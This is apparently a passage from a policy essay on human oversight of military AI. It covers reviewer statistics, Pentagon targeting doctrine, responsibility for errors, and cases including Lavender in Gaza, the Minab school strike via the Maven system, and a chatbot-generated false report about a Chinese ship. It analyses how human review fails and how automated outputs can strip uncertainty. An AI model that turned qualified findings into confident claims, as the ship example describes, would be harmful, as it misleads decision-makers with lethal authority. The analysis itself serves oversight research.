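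In the 2024 analysis, neither displayed confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference on average. A score helps only if it is accurate and the reviewer knows how to use it, and many of these experiments may not have met both conditions. In the newer studies of generative AI, people did gain more from systems that explained their answers. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the explanations may not be the cause, since those experiments also differed from the others in other ways.

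The reviewer could also decide before he sees the advice. If the system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will give the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer will be right almost 99% of the time. In the other 23% the system is right about five times out of six, so the reviewer should not simply overrule it, but these are the cases where a third look is worthwhile. If the drone settled all 230 disagreements in 1,000 cases correctly, only the ten errors that both had made would remain, compared with 50 from the system alone.

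A reviewer who sees the advice first may adopt it, and then his agreement is no evidence that the advice is right. The aircraft experiments can't show how much this matters, because everyone in them answered before seeing the advice. Answering first also takes the reviewer more time, since he has to work through each case himself. An organisation that introduced automation to save that time will be tempted to let reviewers see the advice first.

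### Appropriate levels of human judgement

American policy on autonomous weapons relies on human judgment without specifying how well the person must perform. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires reviews to ensure that the design of such weapons allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". There is a reasonable case for the vague wording, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles allows a few seconds for judgment, while a planned raid allows days, and one fixed standard would suit neither. But the directive's phrase covers only what a design allows, and doesn't specify how much time operators must have, what they must be able to see, or how many of the system's errors they should be able to catch.

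In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in September, and no new version appears to have been widely reported.

The Pentagon has already revised a separate document, the military's doctrine for choosing targets. It did so in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and anticipates others "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who must start a strike delays it by hesitating, but if she could only stop it, the strike would go ahead while she made up her mind, and her awareness of an error would have an effect only if it came in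 time.

The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even so, the Pentagon is moving towards more autonomy. On 30 September 2026 it announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

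In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without a treaty or any means of verification. The Straits Times notes that security experts from both countries have called for guardrails on military AI, including its use in nuclear weapons.

Even if both governments keep to the statement, it covers only the last step. A president who must decide within minutes would rely on warnings that computers had already sorted and interpreted. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could look at separate sensors. If a single automated summary had replaced those sensors, a human would still have controlled the decision but would have been much less likely to see that the alarm was false.

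### Who answers for the error

Some objections to autonomous weapons concern accuracy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That objection would no longer apply if the technology became reliable enough. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called such weapons "morally repugnant". His objection would remain however few mistakes they made.

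The moral argument for human decisions is that whoever kills or imprisons a person owes an answer to that person or to the family. A person who makes the decision can give reasons, admit a mistake and accept punishment. A machine can't do any of this in a way that would satisfy the family, so if no person decided the case, the family has nobody to ask. On this view, a human should decide even when this doesn't improve accuracy.

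Requiring a human to make the decision, so that somebody is responsible for it, can lead to more wrongful deaths. If a system would wrongly kill 40 people on its own and 50 with a human decider, the requirement adds ten deaths. A defender may reply that responsibility prevents other deaths that this comparison leaves out, for example by making officers reluctant to start a doubtful campaign. That is possible, but the moral argument then depends on a claim about outcomes, which needs evidence.

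A person can also answer for a system without deciding each case. In DeWees's scheme, for example, a commander enters the values in advance. Although this avoids the extra deaths, the commander can explain why she trusted the system in general but not why it chose this particular house.

Holding people responsible for their decisions changes what they do, though not always for the better. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without recommendations to the judge. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the advice reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges, who could share the blame with the algorithm. Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed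 recommendations to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before a contested election, then returned to their usual practice. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. The public hears about released defendants who commit crimes but seldom about harmless ones jailed until trial, so judges who want to avoid blame will pay more attention to the risk of releasing someone dangerous.

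The most serious objection is that the person may be held responsible for an error she could not have prevented. Suppose the officer at the bridge has fifteen seconds to decide whether to approve a strike. Her screen shows a 95% chance that the convoy is military, and the only picture she can see is the one the system used. The system has an undiscovered fault that makes it mistake canvas-covered farm trucks for army trucks. She approves the strike, which kills farmers. She had no way to tell this convoy from others scored at 95%, so she could have saved the farmers only by refusing every strike with that score. If the score is accurate on average, that would mean refusing 19 correct recommendations for each wrong one.

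Her signature gives the farmers' families someone to blame, but blaming her would not help find the fault, and it would draw attention away from the people who could have found it. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing orders require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting error comes from the organisation and not from a bias in the operator.

The argument for a responsible human still holds despite this objection, but only under stricter conditions. To be fairly responsible for a particular strike, the officer needs information that the system did not use, enough time to consider it, some knowledge of when the system fails, and the freedom to refuse without damaging her career. An army can check whether its officers have these things by inserting known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch and how many correct recommendations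 they reject. If the officers catch almost none of the errors, the commanders who set the pace of approvals and accepted the system had a better chance of preventing the farmers' deaths than the officer did, and they should be held responsible instead of her.

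## AI in intelligence and targeting in Gaza and Iran

The hypothetical officer at the bridge had fifteen seconds to approve a strike and could see only the picture the system had already used. Israeli intelligence officers have described much the same job in Gaza, with about twenty seconds for each name. Two further cases come from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, American missiles hit a school that a military database still listed as a military site. That spring, a false intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In all three cases, there was good reason for doubt before anyone acted. Most of the inside detail comes from anonymous sources, and the armed forces concerned have published very little.

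### Lavender and the accepted 10%

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli machine learning system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked up to 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged about 90% of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer, who called himself a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man.

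Each score carried some uncertainty, and the commanders knew when they approved the lists that a sample had shown an error rate of 10%. But the lists did not show how uncertain each case was, because a man with a middling score and a man with a very high one both appeared only as names.

If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, or roughly one in 600 of Gaza's population. But the rate may not have held for the whole list. One officer said the number of names depended on the threshold the army set, and that a looser definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so an error rate measured before the change is probably too low afterwards. The people who checked the sample also had to rely on intelligence about the men. If a man had been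 mistaken for a militant in that intelligence because they shared a nickname, or because the militant had once owned his phone, the check could confirm the mistake.

Under the threshold rule, a 90% probability that a man is a militant justifies an attack only if killing a wrongly identified man is less than nine times as bad as leaving a real militant alive. This comparison leaves out the other people in the building. The officers said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking militant and often bombed such militants at home. In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes that each kill the target and five other people, the ten strikes on wrongly identified men kill 60 people for no military gain. The other 90 strikes kill 450 bystanders, who would die even if every target were correctly identified.

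A reviewer who checks only whether a target is male will catch Lavender's mistakes about women but miss a militant's brother, a namesake or a civil defence worker. The time saved is small compared with the stakes. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts could finish the longer check in a little over two weeks. The extra time would have helped only if the analysts had used it to examine evidence that Lavender had not already used. The commanders could have ordered such a check, or raised the threshold for marking someone as a target, at any point.

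The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of the AI centre in the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 described using machine learning in 2021 to find members of Hamas, though he too said that people made the decisions.

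The more important disagreement is about the review. Officers can skip an independent examination even when a directive requires it, so the statement does not refute what the six described. No one has published records that would confirm the 10% or the 20 seconds, or show how many of the people on the lists the army attacked. Militaries seldom acknowledge such errors. According to Airwars, an organisation that investigates civilian deaths, the first military admission of civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes would be an American one, about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

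### A school in the target database

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation whose sources include officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Other counts are higher. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

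The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, commercial satellite pictures from 2017 showed that the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances. Pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch, painted walls and children's play markings. Other buildings on the block belonged to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Just Security regards those as a lawful target, so the question is why the military also treated the school as one.

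In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to MIDB, the database from which the military develops its targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times after that, but nobody updated its entry in the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, although government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

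The broken link, the best-known part of the story, may not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used pictures about seven years old, which would date them to around 2019. Commercial pictures from 2018 already showed the football pitch. If both reports are right, people probably looked at pictures of a school and saw a military site because the database called it one, though the military's pictures may have been less clear or slightly older than reported. Either way, the analyst's note was only one of several ways to discover the mistake.

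The older a record is, the more reason there is to doubt it. Suppose that one military site in a hundred changes its use each year. A classification unchecked for seven years would then be wrong about 7% of the time, and a list of 1,000 such targets would contain about 68 mistakes. A simple program could do this calculation for every entry and send the oldest ones to a person for review, even if it could not detect that a site had become a school. It would need the date when someone last examined each site properly. If cursory reviews also update that date, an old mistake will look recently confirmed.

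### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's findings, says negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack and planners had to assess and approve the targets within days. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed them. Officials familiar with the inquiry said confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout.

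These reviewers all seem to have started from the same database entry, so their agreement added little to the evidence. According to Focus.ua's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, an official who took part in the inquiry said that the military had been sure of its intelligence and that Minab showed nobody should ever be too sure.

Speed has military value because an enemy under attack moves its launchers and hides its commanders. But planners could have postponed a strike on a doubtful building for a day or a week with little military disadvantage, unless they thought something inside was about to leave. Spending fewer minutes on each target also made errors more likely, which was a reason to set aside more of the doubtful ones.

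The Decoder describes an optional procedure for raising such doubts, called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. US Central Command, which carried out the strike, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

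The teams the Pentagon had set up to reduce harm to civilians might have noticed the school. ProPublica describes how the programme collapsed after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it examined the Minab site. Checking each of 1,000 targets for fifteen minutes takes 250 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days could do that in about three days, which might just have fitted the schedule, but one person would need a month. Fifteen minutes may not have been enough, though a playground is fairly easy to recognise in current pictures.

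### Maven and the question of blame

The planners used the Maven Smart System, a product of the American company Palantir that combines data from more than 150 sources. An official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said that a commander can identify a target in the system and then choose how to attack it by clicking on a screen. According to the officials cited in the Bloomberg investigation, some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do at Minab.

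Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing indicated a fault in its software. No published evidence contradicts the claim about the software. If the database listed a military site and Maven displayed one, the software worked as designed. But Palantir's statement about its responsibilities, together with the officials' statements, suggests a gap in the process, because staff relied on the software for a check that the company did not consider the software's job. Experiments on automation bias have found people accepting a machine's wrong answer, while staff in the Minab case took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

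The role of language models is less clear. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, contrary to the first reports, a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had any role in the strike. The answer matters for judging Claude, but the basic error had been in the database for years before anyone connected a language model to it.

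Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, blames people. He said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the military had neglected targeting as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. The history of the database supports him, though he might be inclined to defend AI because he helped bring it into the armed forces. A commentary in Lawfare also faults the Pentagon's process for selecting targets rather than the use of AI in it.

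This seems right about the origin of the mistake, but it is less convincing as a complete defence of the technology, because tools like Maven made it practical to approve so many targets in so few days. Without them, there would have been too few analysts to carry out the same order, and planners might have had to drop the least certain sites. They might also have checked the sites just as badly. Older Pentagon figures in the Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, but they concern a different task, and nobody has reported that Maven misread a picture of the school.

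### What the inquiries have found

Within days, an initial military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. According to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), the mission reached this conclusion because American forces had not taken feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet,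 but the Los Angeles Times also reports the war-crime finding.

The Pentagon's report would settle many of these questions. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth were telling staff it would not appear before the elections, while the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was continuing. Bills in both houses of Congress are meant to force its release. On 22 November, almost three weeks after the vote, the Russian news site 72news.ru (2026), drawing on The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been officially named. Accounts of the 2019 note, the staff's reliance on Maven and the inquiry's view of both therefore still depend on unnamed officials.

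Palantir has since given Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that might disqualify it. By November the company was emphasising civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The new functions suggest that software can do at least part of the check that staff had expected of it, though they do not prove that the old software failed to work as specified. Some targeting experts have proposed an even simpler check, comparing each target with a public service such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

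The effectiveness of such a check depends on the sources it compares. It could easily have found a conflict between a database entry and a public map that showed a school. It would find no conflict if the map came from the same outdated source, or if an enemy had put a false label on it. Staff may also start to treat a target that passes the new check as verified, which would repeat the earlier mistake.

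### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. That September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false and came from a chatbot.

Their four sources described how it happened, as The Indian Express recounts. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with secret intercepts and public information. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report and sent it out. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look. More experienced analysts checked the underlying information and found the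 mistake.

Nobody has published what the chatbot wrote, so this hypothetical example shows how doubt can disappear in the rewriting. Suppose a ship's manifest lists metal tubes of a certain size, and the chatbot answers that they are "consistent with" parts for a uranium centrifuge. That can be true even if the ship is unlikely to be carrying centrifuge parts. If one ship in 10,000 carries them, and one in 100 of the others carries ordinary tubes of the same kind, then only about 1% of the ships with such tubes are carrying centrifuge parts. The analyst then asks for a report in the standard form, and the chatbot's report opens with "The vessel is transporting centrifuge components." It omits the manifest, the word "consistent" and the innocent explanations, so a commander who reads it cannot tell whether the claim is well supported or has only a 1% chance of being true.

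Conscientious writers and editors can also cut qualifications to make a report shorter, but a person who has to write the sentence herself may notice that she doesn't know it to be true. A language model can turn almost any notes into a complete, correctly formatted report in seconds, so readers can no longer take good form as a sign that somebody has thought the matter through. Defense One cites research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results. The second use of AI started from the first answer and added no evidence, so the polished report was no more reliable than that mistaken answer.

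It is also unknown whether the chatbot presented its wrong interpretation as certain or mentioned other explanations that the rewriting removed. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew about the misinterpretation, or what checks the report had passed. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial one. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that had supplied the original intelligence commented.

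One source said that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's estimate, and China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest. The danger was still serious, because Chinese leaders would have seen armed Americans seize a ship on a false charge and would have had to guess why.

Human checking worked here. The analysts could go back to a document and read it, whereas Stanislav Petrov had only minutes and no way to inspect the missiles he doubted. Sending up aircraft was also reversible, as was starting the bombers' engines in 1980. Preparing an operation while somebody verifies the reason for it can be sensible, but the accounts do not show whether that was the plan or whether an official happened to ask in time. If it was luck, the next such report may get through. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies,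 and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that the government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

### Which remedy fits which case

Armies are likely to consider three improvements after such failures, and each would have helped in some of these cases more than in others.

| Case | Better confidence estimates from the machine | Better data links | More time |
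|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Little help, because commanders already knew and accepted an error rate | Might have cleared some namesakes and owners of second-hand phones | Useful only for examining separate evidence |
| Minab | Little help, unless the estimate reflected the age of the record | Probably, if someone had acted on the 2019 note | Probably, if someone had used it to examine recent pictures |
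| Chinese ship | Possibly, if the chatbot had doubts and the report kept them | Only a link from the report back to the manifest | Yes, since a closer look did stop the operation |

Calibration and abstention help least when the error is already in the information the model is given. A perfectly calibrated system that learned from generally reliable military records would also have been confident about Minab. A chatbot that declined to identify the cargo would have prevented the false report, unless the analyst rephrased the question until it answered.

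A low error rate is also not enough. If the school had been the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the process would have been right 99.9% of the time, with an error rate one hundredth of Lavender's reported rate, and the strike would still have killed all those children. To guard against losses like these, a command has to identify which targets would be worst to get wrong and spend its checking time on them, starting with buildings near homes and playgrounds.

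More time is an easy remedy to recommend, but it can easily be wasted if reviewers have no reason to question a target's label. The American military had almost seven years between the analyst's note and the strike, and people looked at the building repeatedly in that period, but they had no such reason. A reviewer assigned to find evidence that the site was civilian would have had one, and so would a member of the civilian-harm team.

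Data links can spread errors as well as correct information. The report about the Chinese ship spread quickly because the military's communication channels worked, and everyone who received it got the same error. If the analyst's tool had been connected to the target database, the link could have carried a mistaken note as easily as a correct one. A link is safer when it passes on the source and date along with the conclusion. With such a link, the planners in 2026 would have seen when someone last examined the Minab site and what they found, and the officers preparing to board the ship could have opened the manifest before the aircraft took off.
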